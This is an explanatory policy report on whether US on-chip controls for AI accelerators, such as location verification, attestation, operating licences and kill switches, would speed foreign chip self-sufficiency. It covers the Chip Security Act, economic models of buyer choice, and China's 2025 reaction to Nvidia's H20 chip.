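# Whether on-chip controls accelerate foreign semiconductor self-sufficiency

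## The controls, the claim and what self-sufficiency means

On-chip controls are features in a chip, its firmware (the built-in software that runs the hardware) or attached equipment that let an outside party verify, limit or stop the chip's use. Some US lawmakers and researchers want them in AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run AI models, mainly to enforce export rules. Exporters need a US licence to ship the most capable accelerators, but smugglers still get some into China. *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page from CAIS Action Fund, gives an estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the smuggling indisputable but its exact volume unknown.

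Critics argue that on-chip controls would backfire. A government that fears a foreign power can monitor or disable its chips has a reason to make its own, and China already has the money and the policy to try. Whether the controls would speed up that effort depends on the type of control, the part of the chip industry, and what counts as progress.

An AI accelerator performs huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once, and these operations make up most of the work of training or running a neural network. Nvidia, a US company, designs the leading accelerators, including the H100, the H200 and the later Blackwell generation. AMD and Google design competing chips. None of the three runs its own chip factories. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of their processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked and delivers data fast enough to keep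 the processor from sitting idle. Huawei designs the best-known Chinese line, Ascend, and relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to make it.

### Four kinds of control

Location verification, in the form that most proposals favour, works by timing a reply. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key held in its hardware and sends it back. The signature tells the server which chip replied, and the delay sets a limit on how far away that chip can be. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go out and come back, so:

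maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × delay ÷ 2

A reply after 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 km of the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is more than 1,900 km away. A cautious checker would use the full speed of light, 300 km per millisecond, because radio links can be faster than ordinary fibre. That raises the limit to 750 km, and Hainan is still too far away.

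Slow processing, roundabout routes and smugglers can all lengthen the delay, but nobody can make the signal arrive early. A quick reply therefore shows that the chip is near the landmark, although a slow or missing reply reveals very little about its location. CAIS Action Fund gives the accuracy as about 50 miles (80 km). By the formula above, that requires a round trip of 0.8 milliseconds, so each data centre would need a landmark nearby and the chip would have to reply with almost no delay.

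The timing check tells the outside party the chip's rough location but nothing about its computation, and it cannot slow or stop the chip. According to CAIS Action Fund, a software update is enough to add the check, and working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100. The CSET researchers judged timing checks and physical inspections the most feasible methods, ahead of inventory tools, video inspections and mail-in inspections. They want the first two used together, with inspectors following up leads from the timing checks. They also think the shortcomings of such checks have had too little attention. One weakness is that anyone who copies the secret key out of a chip can run a decoy beside the landmark while the real chip works somewhere else.

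Remote attestation lets an outside verifier check what a chip is and what software it is running. The verifier sends a fresh random number. A protected part of the chip computes a short fingerprint of the chip's firmware and settings, signs the fingerprint and the number with a key that the manufacturer installed, and returns the result. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the fingerprint with those of approved versions, because altered firmware gives a different fingerprint.

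Nvidia already sells attestation to customers who want proof that nobody has tampered with the machines handling their data. *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024) proposes extending it so that a chip's user could prove how much computation or which dataset a training run used without handing over the data. Attestation doesn't stop anything by itself, but it supports the other controls, because a chip's reply to a location check is only as trustworthy as the firmware that sent it.

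An operating licence is a cryptographic key that expires. In the CNAS design, a security module on the accelerator checks for a valid key specific to that chip and blocks the chip if the key has not been renewed. The manufacturer or a regulator issues new keys periodically and can refuse renewal, for instance after finding that the owner bought the chip from a smuggler or will not take part in a required check. The module also needs a clock or usage counter that the owner cannot turn back. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to build adequate hardware security, because commercial versions of these features were not designed to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the chip in a laboratory. Cruder licences in firmware could be ready sooner.

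Remote disablement, the "kill switch" of the public debate, works the opposite way from an operating licence. The chip runs until an outside party sends it an authenticated order to stop. An owner can block that order by disconnecting the chip from the network, but a disconnected chip under an operating licence stops when its key runs out. The licence is therefore the more serious threat to a buyer worried about foreign coercion, although the kill switch gets most of the attention. Third parties also pose a danger. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that hackers could exploit a security mechanism to disable chips in American and allied systems, which use the same hardware.

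### The Chip Security Act

The main attempt to write on-chip controls into law began with the *Chip Security Act* (2025), a bill from Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga requiring the Secretary of Commerce to issue standards for "chip security mechanisms". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

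Under the March text, the Secretary has one year from enactment to require a mechanism on every covered chip exported to or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a destination of concern. By the same deadline, the Secretary must issue a rule requiring reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs export controls, of chips whose location a mechanism cannot confirm and of attempted tampering. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal training who quotes the text at length, notes that the 2025 bill gave 180 days for each of these steps. A study of stronger mechanisms is due two years after enactment, and the Secretary may then take up to two more years to require them. If Congress enacts the bill in December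 2026, basic mechanisms are due by December 2027 and stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030.

Rehman wants Commerce to move faster. The slow timetable also matters for self-sufficiency, because it gives foreign governments and buyers up to four years' notice of a possible control. They may change their behaviour because they expect the control, before any chip carries it, which is called an anticipation effect.

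The mechanism need not be on the chip. The March definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical security, and one method is enough. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate of the committee's version, lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers among the possibilities. (A legal attestation is a company's signed statement that all its chips are accounted for, and is unrelated to remote attestation.) Commerce would choose the method, and it could carry out the Act with inspectors and paperwork alone. Supporters do not always present it that way. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's press release on the vote, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), John Moolenaar, chairman of the House select committee on China, praises the bill for "implementing location verification".

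The budget analysts expect the Bureau to need ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They also expect it to refuse more export licences because of the Act. Some of the Act's effect on foreign buyers would then come through ordinary licensing rather than on-chip controls.

In June, Huizenga (2026) proposed adding a softer version of the Act to the House's annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The March text called for verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text ties the duty to the recommendations of a Commerce study, due 210 days after enactment, and makes reporting optional. Mechanisms may differ by region and company. The Act would not apply to chips inside the United States or oblige Commerce to require physical hardware changes for location checks.

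The June text also contains a safeguard against the outcome critics predict. Commerce would compare foreign accelerators with American ones every year. It could waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they unduly burdened US competitiveness and existing export law had failed to deal with a large enough volume of foreign chips that lack such a mechanism. Huizenga evidently thought buyers might turn to untracked alternatives.

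The June text provides that nothing in it may "be construed to direct the Secretary" to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing (making a chip stop working outside a set area). This means the Act does not order Commerce to require kill switches, but it does not stop Commerce from doing so under some other power. The same list of rules leaves the department's other enforcement authority intact. CAIS Action Fund, which quotes the list from an earlier draft, therefore claims too much when it concludes that the Act forbids kill switches. The later study of enhancements must also look at methods for preventing "unauthorized use" of chips. The 2025 Senate bill went further and called for the Commerce and Defense Departments to examine ways to "modify the functionality" of covered chips, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted. A wary foreign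 buyer could conclude that the law does not require a kill switch but does not firmly rule one out.

There is a similar gap on privacy. CAIS Action Fund says that companies would hold the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But the March text, as Rehman observes, would allow Commerce to build its own register of where each exported chip is and who uses it, though it would not require the department to do so.

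By 5 December 2026 the Act was close to passage but was not law. In July, Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, would include it. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported the same plan and the Chinese embassy's condemnation. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). A day later Faisal (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described Scott's approval as the last one needed and expected the full defence text within days. Until that text appears, nobody outside the negotiations can be sure whether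 it will use the March wording, the June wording or something else.

Congress is considering two other bills alongside it. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would tighten limits on exports of the equipment China needs to make chips. If all three pass together, Chinese planners will face a tracking rule and two tighter export bans at the same time, and it will be very hard to tell which of them prompted any particular Chinese response.

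No US statute yet requires an on-chip control. The measure in force is the export ban, meaning a prohibition or a licence that officials normally refuse, with exceptions such as the H200, which Washington allows into China case by case. Remote attestation is in wide commercial use, and customers turn it on for their own purposes. No statute requires location checks so far, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement is the company's own. Compulsory location verification is a proposal, and under the Chip Security Act it is only one option among several. Neither the March nor the June text calls for remote disablement. Some commercial products have hardware operating licences, but using them to enforce export rules on AI accelerators is still a think tank's idea.

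### The layers of self-sufficiency

Self-sufficiency here means that a country can design and make the chips it needs without inputs that a foreign state can withhold. A country can be self-sufficient in one part of the industry but not in another.

| Layer | What it involves | Leading suppliers outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | The processor's architecture, and the specialised software that engineers use to lay out its circuits | Nvidia, AMD and Google for processors; Synopsys and Cadence for design tools |
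| Fabrication | Printing the circuits on silicon wafers and packaging the finished parts | TSMC, Samsung, Intel |
| Memory | HBM stacks that sit beside the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Manufacturing equipment | Machines that print, etch, deposit and inspect | ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron |
| Software | Programming tools and libraries that let developers use the chip | Nvidia, with its CUDA platform |

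A Chinese-designed accelerator with South Korean memory, made on Dutch machines, counts as domestic in sales figures. But its production is not self-sufficient, because the South Korean and Dutch governments could interrupt it, and so could the US government through its control over American components in the machines.

The layers also respond to different pressures. An on-chip control makes the finished American accelerator less attractive to buyers. This directly benefits rival designers such as Huawei and the programmers who adapt AI software to Huawei's chips. Makers of lithography machines and HBM benefit only indirectly, if higher demand for Chinese accelerators brings them orders and funding. Export bans on chipmaking tools put direct pressure on those upstream layers.

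### Three versions of the claim

The claim that on-chip controls accelerate self-sufficiency may mean any of three things. The purchasing claim is that foreign customers will buy fewer US chips. The investment claim is that governments and companies will put more money into domestic chips. The timing claim is that a country will become self-sufficient sooner than it otherwise would. Only the timing claim is about self-sufficiency itself. It is also the hardest to test, because it compares a future date with the date the country would have become self-sufficient without the controls.

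Trade associations have mostly made an even narrower argument. The Information Technology Industry Council, for example, has warned that tracking requirements could make US chip companies less competitive, a warning CAIS Action Fund quotes to rebut. A lost sale in Malaysia or the Gulf would support that warning without showing that China or Malaysia had come any closer to making its own accelerators.

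A fall in purchases, even in China, does not establish the timing claim. A Chinese company that turns down an Nvidia chip may rent computing power abroad, keep its old hardware longer, or train smaller models, and none of these adds manufacturing capacity in China. If the company orders from Huawei instead, and Huawei is already selling every chip its suppliers can make, the order lengthens the queue or raises the price. Output then grows only if someone builds more capacity, which requires equipment as well as customers.

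Extra investment leaves a gap too. A country becomes independent when its slowest layer is ready:

date of independence = the latest of the dates for design, fabrication, memory, equipment and software

Suppose, using invented dates, that a country would master design in 2028, software in 2029, memory in 2031, fabrication in 2032 and equipment in 2035. If on-chip controls drew in enough money to speed up design and software by two years each, the country would still not be independent until 2035. Independence would come sooner only if the money sped up equipment development. Better designs and software would help the country get more performance from the chips it can already make, but they would not end its dependence on foreign suppliers any sooner.

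A country can buy more American chips even as it becomes more self-sufficient. A buyer who expects tracking to begin in December 2027 has a reason to stock up on American chips before then, while the buyer's government invests heavily in local factories because of the same deadline. Sales data from those months would show US exports rising, which would seem to refute the critics even though the effect they fear was already under way.

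Then there is the matter of cause. Export bans give Chinese firms a reason to develop substitutes, and domestic-chip mandates, the government instructions that make buyers choose local chips, secure customers for them. Both were at work before Congress took up the Chip Security Act. The self-sufficiency that on-chip controls cause beyond what would have happened anyway is their added effect. For the timing claim, one can measure it in years:

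added effect = date of independence without on-chip controls − date with them

A positive number means that the controls brought independence forward. The number could be zero if bans and mandates already speed up self-sufficiency as much as the equipment bottleneck allows, or negative if the controls let Washington relax its bans. In 2024, CNAS suggested that the Commerce Department might ease its policy of refusal for lower-risk customers in China whose chips had the right security features. However, the package before Congress in December 2026 pairs chip security with a tighter ban.

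## The economic reasoning for and against an acceleration effect

Whether on-chip controls push a country towards making its own chips depends on what its buyers could get otherwise. The main arguments for an acceleration effect start from the case where buyers could have had the same chip without a kill switch, so adding one makes the chip worse for them. The main arguments against it start from the case where buyers could not have had the chip at all. Getting one with a kill switch is then an improvement, and it weakens the case for a domestic substitute.

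### Vipra, CNAS and their starting points

In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, the technology policy researcher Jai Vipra (2024) argues that these controls may be self-defeating. US officials restrict chips because they think AI has great economic and military value. If they are right, AI is just as valuable to China, which has a strong reason to spend heavily on its own chips once Washington tries to stop all countries from supplying it. Vipra regards on-chip controls as an extension of that policy and expects them to add to the incentive. The controls would cover fewer chips as China made more of its own, but governments would keep a new power to monitor and stop computing, which is a large part of her objection.

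Her evidence comes from export bans. China improved its chip design and production after the 2022 ban, which experts had predicted would be nearly impossible. India, China and the EU have supported RISC-V, an open-source standard for the interface between a chip and its software, partly to depend less on licences from Arm and Intel. Neither example involves a compulsory control inside an AI accelerator. The examples support her conclusion only if buyers react to a control roughly as they react to a ban.

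Vipra also argues that a foreign government cannot check whether the United States makes unmonitored chips for its own use or keeps a backdoor into the monitored ones, so even a mild control could cause alarm. She does not think separate chip industries are necessarily bad, since they might weaken global AI companies and make them easier to regulate.

Vipra was responding in part to Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, who had argued for on-chip controls in a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) a few months earlier. They take existing export bans as their baseline. The Commerce Department cannot tell who holds a chip after export, so it restricts entire countries. These broad restrictions block sales to harmless customers and risk what CNAS calls the "de-Americanization" of chip supply chains, as foreign firms look for suppliers that Washington cannot control. If chips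 could enforce narrower rules, Commerce could permit more sales and foreign firms would have less reason to leave US suppliers.

CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) adds a reason to expect the bans to spread. As chips and algorithms improve, developers need less hardware to reach a given level of AI capability, so hardware restrictions meant to keep a dangerous capability out of reach have to cover more and more hardware. On-chip controls might prevent this expansion. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for ideas on exempting chips whose hardware limits the training of large models.

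However, the people who developed this argument mostly do not want to apply it to China. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (Tao Burga, 2025) proposes lighter limits for chips with certified security features, but only in allied or neutral countries. Burga excludes China and Russia because a determined state might defeat the features. His plan also would not loosen any limits at first. Rules issued in January 2025 allowed a company in a partly restricted country to receive up to 1,700 H100-class chips a year without a licence. In countries suspected of diversion, such as Malaysia, Burga would keep that limit for certified chips and cut it to 200 for other chips.

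O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are similarly cautious in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. They think governments might need extremely high confidence in the mechanisms before rolling back export controls. They see a more feasible benefit in location checks, which could keep the controls from being extended to third countries that smugglers work through. If they are right, the CNAS argument is strong for Malaysia but weak for China, the country most likely to build a complete chip industry.

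Both arguments can be right. Adding controls to chips that are sold freely makes American chips less attractive, as Vipra expects, while replacing a ban with controls makes them more available, as CNAS expects. The direction of the effect is less clear when controls are added to a ban, as in the package before Congress.

### Weaponized interdependence

The general theory behind Vipra's argument predates AI chips. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI supply chains, recounts how Albert Hirschman showed in 1945 that a large state could turn its partners' dependence on trade into political power. A country is more dependent the harder it would be to replace what it would lose if the trade stopped. Trade figures can be a poor measure of this dependence. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) reports that, across many regressions, the trade balance between two countries explains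 almost nothing about which has power over the other.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) extends the idea from pairs of countries to networks. It argues that many global networks grow around a few heavily connected hubs, because each new user gains most by joining where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. On-chip controls fit this scheme well, because location verification collects a limited kind of information, and a kill switch or an operating licence can cut off the use of chips already inside the buyer's own building.

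In their account, a state also needs suitable laws and agencies. In international finance, the United States could both watch payments and exclude banks. On the internet, it could collect information through American companies but had no legal means of cutting other states off. A foreign official could read the Chip Security Act in terms of these two powers. The act could give Commerce reports on exported chips, and a later government might build on the same system to decide which chips keep running.

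Farrell and Newman expect some states that fear such pressure to try to isolate themselves from the network, and others to try to reshape it. But leaving a hub is hard, because a rival has to persuade many users to move together. They write that states stay until the drawbacks of staying exceed the benefits. Their example from the chip industry is ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that the United States cut off from American suppliers in 2018. The decision appears to have made the Chinese government reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers. This was another ban rather than an on-chip control, and it applied to one company. It suggests that a government's reaction may go well beyond the sales directly affected, because the measure reveals how vulnerable it is.

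The theory does not predict when the reaction will happen or how large it will be, and its authors say it cannot predict precisely which strategies states will choose. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article on export controls against China, asks whether control over the chip supply chain is as powerful a weapon as its advocates claim. If it is weaker than they think, China also has less to fear from it.

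*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models how governments respond to the prospect of coercion. Governments move first and can subsidise a home alternative or restrict the use of foreign inputs. A dominant state then makes demands of foreign firms, threatening to cut off the inputs it controls. A firm complies as long as compliance costs less than losing access, so the dominant state's power is the gap between what the firm earns with access and what it could earn without it. A government that expects threats will try to narrow that gap in advance by improving the home alternative.

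In the simplest version of the model, every country cuts itself off completely, and all end up poorer than they would have been without coercion or defences. Complete separation follows from strong simplifying assumptions, and the model's example is payment systems. But the reasoning also applies to industries with large economies of scale, in which a product becomes more useful as more people use it. AI accelerators are such a product, because programmers write software for the chips people already have.

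### What a buyer stands to lose

An export ban cuts off future purchases. Chips the buyer has already paid for keep working, although repairs and software support may become harder to get. Remote disablement threatens those chips too.

A simple calculation with invented figures shows why this matters. Suppose a foreign chip does work worth 100 over its life, and an equally priced domestic chip does work worth 70. Price then drops out of the comparison. If disablement comes, it comes halfway through the foreign chip's life and destroys the remaining 50. Let *q* be the probability that the buyer gives to this happening:

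expected value of the foreign chip = 100 − 50*q*

A buyer who cares only about the average result switches to the domestic chip if 100 − 50*q* is less than 70. That requires *q* to exceed 0.6. In general:

probability needed for a switch = (foreign value − domestic value) ÷ loss from disablement

In this example, a buyer expects 100 from a foreign chip that is never disabled, 50 from one disabled halfway through its life, and 70 from a domestic chip. If the buyer thinks disablement has a one-in-five chance, the foreign chip's expected value is 90, so the buyer chooses it. The buyer would switch only if the probability were above 0.6. That threshold depends on the size of the loss. Disablement on the first day would lose all 100 and lower the threshold to 0.3. Disablement three-quarters of the way through would lose only 25, so the foreign chip would be worth 5 more than the domestic one even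 if disablement were certain. Sudden disablement could also ruin work in progress. If that added 25 to the original loss of 50, the threshold would fall to 0.4.

The risk that a kill switch will be used discourages people from buying any chip that has one, but an expected sales ban encourages them to buy American chips now. If Washington bans new sales halfway through an American chip's life, the chip still does work worth 100. The buyer therefore prefers it to the chip worth 70 however likely the ban is, and has a reason to buy extra chips before the ban starts. When those chips wear out, the buyer can replace them only with the chip worth 70. A ban already in force leaves the buyer with only that chip from the start.

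For the same reason, threatening to disable chips puts more pressure on their owners than threatening to ban future sales. In Clayton and colleagues' terms, a buyer facing a ban on the next chip would give up at most 30 to avoid it, the difference between the foreign and domestic chips. The owner of a half-used chip would give up as much as 50 to keep it working if no replacement were at hand. A government that cares about outside pressure would notice the stronger threat even if its companies were willing to take the risk.

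Location reporting by itself has a much smaller effect, because it costs too little to make a buyer change supplier. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, estimates that location verification would cost under $1 million for a firmware update and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers. Spread over a million chips, the first-year total is at most $13.50 per chip, while Burga's figures imply a price of about $25,000 for an H100-class chip.

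Any larger effect has to come from the paperwork, a wish for secrecy, or a suspicion that the location check does more than it appears to. If inconvenience and lost privacy from reporting reduce the foreign chip's value to the buyer from 100 to 95, it is still worth much more than the alternative at 70. If the buyer also suspects a hidden kill switch, the foreign chip is worth 95 − 50*q*, and the buyer switches if *q* is above 0.5. Without reporting, the threshold would be 0.6, so reporting lowers it only slightly. Reporting would have a bigger effect if it raised *q* by making the suspicion more believable.

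CSIS warns that tracking rules may make American chips look like instruments of US regulation and let suppliers in Europe or Israel market theirs as neutral. It adds that Beijing would portray even limited tracking as American overreach. But Vipra points out that the most advanced AI chips all use American technology somewhere in their production, so the US government could require on-chip controls in foreign designs too. A supplier that wanted to promise real neutrality would first have to remove the American tools and components, which takes much longer than rebranding.

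The performance gap matters more than any of these details. If the domestic chip is worth 90, the buyer switches once the probability of disablement exceeds 0.2. The table gives this threshold for several cases.

| Value of the domestic chip | Risk of disablement only | With location reporting that costs the buyer 5 | For a government that values independence at 20 per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | No switch at any probability | 0.9 | 0.6 |
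| 70 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 80 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Any risk at all |
| 90 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Prefers domestic without any risk |

The same control could therefore have no effect in one year but lead many buyers to switch to domestic chips a few years later, after those chips had improved. It could also affect two customers in the same country differently. A company training the largest models may value the domestic chip at only 50, while a company running small models for customer service may value it at 90.

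Nobody can observe *q*, which is a belief about what a foreign government will do over several years, and several factors push it in different directions. Fear of retaliation ought to lower it. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, in which Farrell introduces a 2025 essay, describes the United States as easing its own threats so that adversaries will not cripple parts of its economy. But such restraint would be least reliable in a war, when a government would most want its chips to work.

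Buyers may already have been somewhat suspicious before anyone proposed a control, in which case the control accounts only for the increase in suspicion. If the domestic chip is worth 70, a buyer whose suspicion rises from 0.1 to 0.3 because of a new law keeps the same supplier, while one whose suspicion rises from 0.55 to 0.65 switches. This is one reason angry statements about back doors do not translate directly into lost sales.

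Clayton and colleagues find that a dominant state can gain by limiting its own ability to coerce, because other countries then have less reason to build alternatives. For chips, this would mean designing controls that cannot disable them and forbidding officials to add that ability later. The June text of the Chip Security Act does not go that far, so a buyer would probably still see some risk of its chips being disabled.

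### Why a government might switch before its companies do

A company values chips for the work they will do for it. A government may also care about skills, bargaining power and whether the country's computing would survive a crisis. Suppose the government values this independence at 20 per domestic chip, which raises the chip's value from 70 to 90. It then prefers the domestic chip to the foreign one, worth 100 − 50*q*, if *q* is above 0.2, while the company prefers it only if *q* is above 0.6.

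When *q* is between these two figures, the government wants the company to switch to the domestic chip, but the company will not do so on its own. At *q* = 0.3, for instance, the company expects 85 from the foreign chip and 70 from the domestic one. A subsidy of a little more than 15 per domestic chip would make it switch. A mandate to use domestic chips would have the same result without the subsidy. On-chip controls may therefore accelerate self-sufficiency mainly by influencing officials, and a survey that found companies content with American chips would miss this effect.

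The bottom row of the table shows a limit to this effect. A government that values independence at 20 and has a domestic chip worth 90 prefers the domestic chip even if disablement is impossible, so on-chip controls do not change its choice. The controls make the most difference to undecided governments, and less to a government that long ago decided to replace American chips regardless of US policy.

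A country's need for security may also fall once it has a modest alternative. Clayton and colleagues find that the dominant state's power grows disproportionately as it approaches complete control of an input. It has much more power with 95 per cent of supply than with 85, because the extra 10 per cent available elsewhere can keep a medium-sized economy going during a dispute. The first domestic chips therefore provide the most protection. Once a country has them, a new control gives it less reason to expand production than it would have before, though the country may still fear for its installed American chips.

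Adoption by some buyers can also change what others choose. Suppose private companies estimate *q* at 0.45 and stay with the foreign chip when the domestic one is worth 70. A mandate then forces state-owned companies to buy domestic chips, their programmers fix the software, and the domestic chip's value to everyone rises to 80. The probability needed for a switch falls to 0.4, so the private companies switch without being ordered to. The mandate has made many users move together, which Farrell and Newman say is very hard for a rival hub to do. The on-chip control also contributes, because the private companies would have stayed with the foreign chip if *q* were zero.

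### Factories that are already full

All of this concerns what people want to buy. More orders lead to more chips only if somebody can make them.

Suppose domestic factories can make 100 chips a year and have orders for 70. An on-chip control on American chips then brings them orders for 20 more. Output rises to 90 within months, and the control has helped the local industry. If the factories instead have orders for 130, they are already at full capacity, with a backlog of 30. The same 20 orders raise the backlog to 50, and output stays at 100 until someone invests in more capacity.

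Suppose a new production line costs 3,000, takes three years to build and makes 50 chips a year for five years, or 250 in all. If each chip earns a profit of 10 before the cost of the line, the total is 2,500, which is less than the line costs, so nobody builds it. If the longer queue lets the factory charge 3 more per chip, the total rises to 3,250 and the line is worth building. The on-chip control has then raised capacity from 100 to 150 chips a year, but the first extra chip arrives three years later.

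The control could also help by making future demand more certain. Investors in a country under an export ban have to worry that Washington will lift the ban and let American chips back in. Suppose they see a 50% chance of this and expect a profit of 14 per chip. If the ban stays, they sell all 250 chips and earn 3,500. If it ends, they sell only 100 and earn 1,400. The average is 2,450, which is too little for them to build. But if the returning American chips carry a kill switch that frightens customers, the investors might still sell 200 chips and earn 2,800. That raises the average to 3,150, which is enough for them to build. This is perhaps the best economic argument that on-chip controls could matter even where a ban already keeps American chips out, but it depends on customers still fearing the kill switch after the ban ends.

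Money helps chipmakers expand only if they can buy the machines they need. An older CSET brief, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, describes how China's subsidies to its chip designers and factories paid for foreign equipment, materials, design software and licences that only the United States and its allies could supply. If existing lines make 100 chips a year and an export ban on equipment limits a new line to 20, output stops at 120 however many customers are waiting. Higher prices may still encourage someone to develop local equipment, but that takes longer than installing a machine from abroad.

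Chip design has its own economies of scale. According to CSIS, developing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million at the 5-nanometre generation, and major changes normally take two to three years. A $500 million design cost works out to $5,000 per chip if 100,000 are made and $1,000 if 500,000 are made. Extra orders could therefore make a domestic designer much more competitive, provided a factory can fill them. If the factory can make only 100,000 chips, the designer still has to recover $5,000 on each.

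### Predictions under open sales, a ban and a mandate

If sales are allowed, on-chip controls should reduce American sales most among buyers with good alternatives. Kill switches and operating licences should have a much larger effect than location checks. Stockpiling might raise purchases before the controls take effect and lower them afterwards. Domestic output in the buyers' countries should rise quickly if factories there have spare capacity, but otherwise only after several years. If many buyers with poor alternatives gave up American chips over a location rule alone, either the model's estimate of their distrust of the rule would be too low or a government would be telling them what to buy.

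Under an effective ban, legal purchases are already close to zero, so a control can do little to reduce them further, but it can still reduce smuggling. If location checks stopped half of the 140,000 chips that CAIS Action Fund estimates were smuggled in 2024, buyers of 70,000 chips a year would have to look elsewhere, and only some of them would order domestic chips. Because the control tightens the ban in this case, its effect should depend on how much it improves enforcement and should be small compared with the ban's own. A control that replaced the ban should have the opposite effect, because American sales would recover and domestic designers would lose orders unless the government protected them.

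A domestic-chip mandate leaves even less for an on-chip control to change, because companies covered by the mandate must buy local chips whether or not American ones can report their location. Only companies that are exempt from the mandate or evade it can still choose. However, the control could cause a large change in purchases if it led a government to introduce or tighten a mandate. Evidence for this would include officials tightening their rules soon after new tracking proposals, even when Washington was relaxing its bans. If officials had ordered companies to buy domestic chips before they had any reason to expect tracking, the original order must have had another cause.

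## What Chinese authorities said about tracking, and the H20 case

In the summer of 2025, the US government allowed Nvidia to resume selling its H20 AI accelerator in China while US politicians were discussing ways to track such chips. Within weeks, Chinese officials were telling companies not to buy it. No US law yet required chips to report their location, so if tracking influenced the officials, they were reacting to the prospect of a requirement. They also had other reasons to reject the chip, and the order of events helps separate those reasons from concerns about tracking.

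### From the May bill to the July summons

Nvidia designed the H20, a less capable relative of the H100, to sell in China under US export limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025. On 9 May Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first Chip Security Act, which got little significant media attention at the time, according to Asia Times. A House version followed the same month. Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* at the start of August that the legislation had not moved through Congress since.

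The H20 then became part of a trade negotiation. Asia Times reports that after talks in London on 9 June, China agreed to resume rare earth shipments, and the United States agreed to resume shipments of H20s and aircraft engine parts and to let Chinese firms use American chip-design software. China's Ministry of Commerce later denied having asked for the H20's return. Nvidia announced in mid-July that sales could restart. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, explained the decision on CNBC on 15 July, saying that the United States sold China only its fourth-best chip and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

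Six days later, on 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, warned on the social media platform WeChat about back doors in foreign chips, devices and software. It said manufacturers could use the back doors to switch on cameras and microphones or collect data. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates its advice that people in "key confidential positions" could use Chinese chips and operating systems. Chinascope's *China’s Security Ministry Warns of Foreign-Made Tech ‘Backdoors’* adds that the ministry also worried about remote maintenance functions and software updates. Both accounts describe a warning about foreign technology in general. An H20 has no camera or microphone, and the advice concerned secret work rather than commercial data centres.

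In the same week, the White House published its AI Action Plan. It recommended that the Commerce Department and two White House offices "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. The recommendation was not binding, but it added the administration's support to an idea that had been in a stalled bill. American and Chinese negotiators met again in Stockholm on 28 and 29 July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia.

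### The summons and Nvidia's answer

The CAC gave two grounds in its public statement: US lawmakers had called for exported advanced chips to carry "tracking and location" features, and US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and "remote shutdown" were already mature. Citing Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, it told Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting material. It offered no technical evidence that any H20 contained a backdoor.

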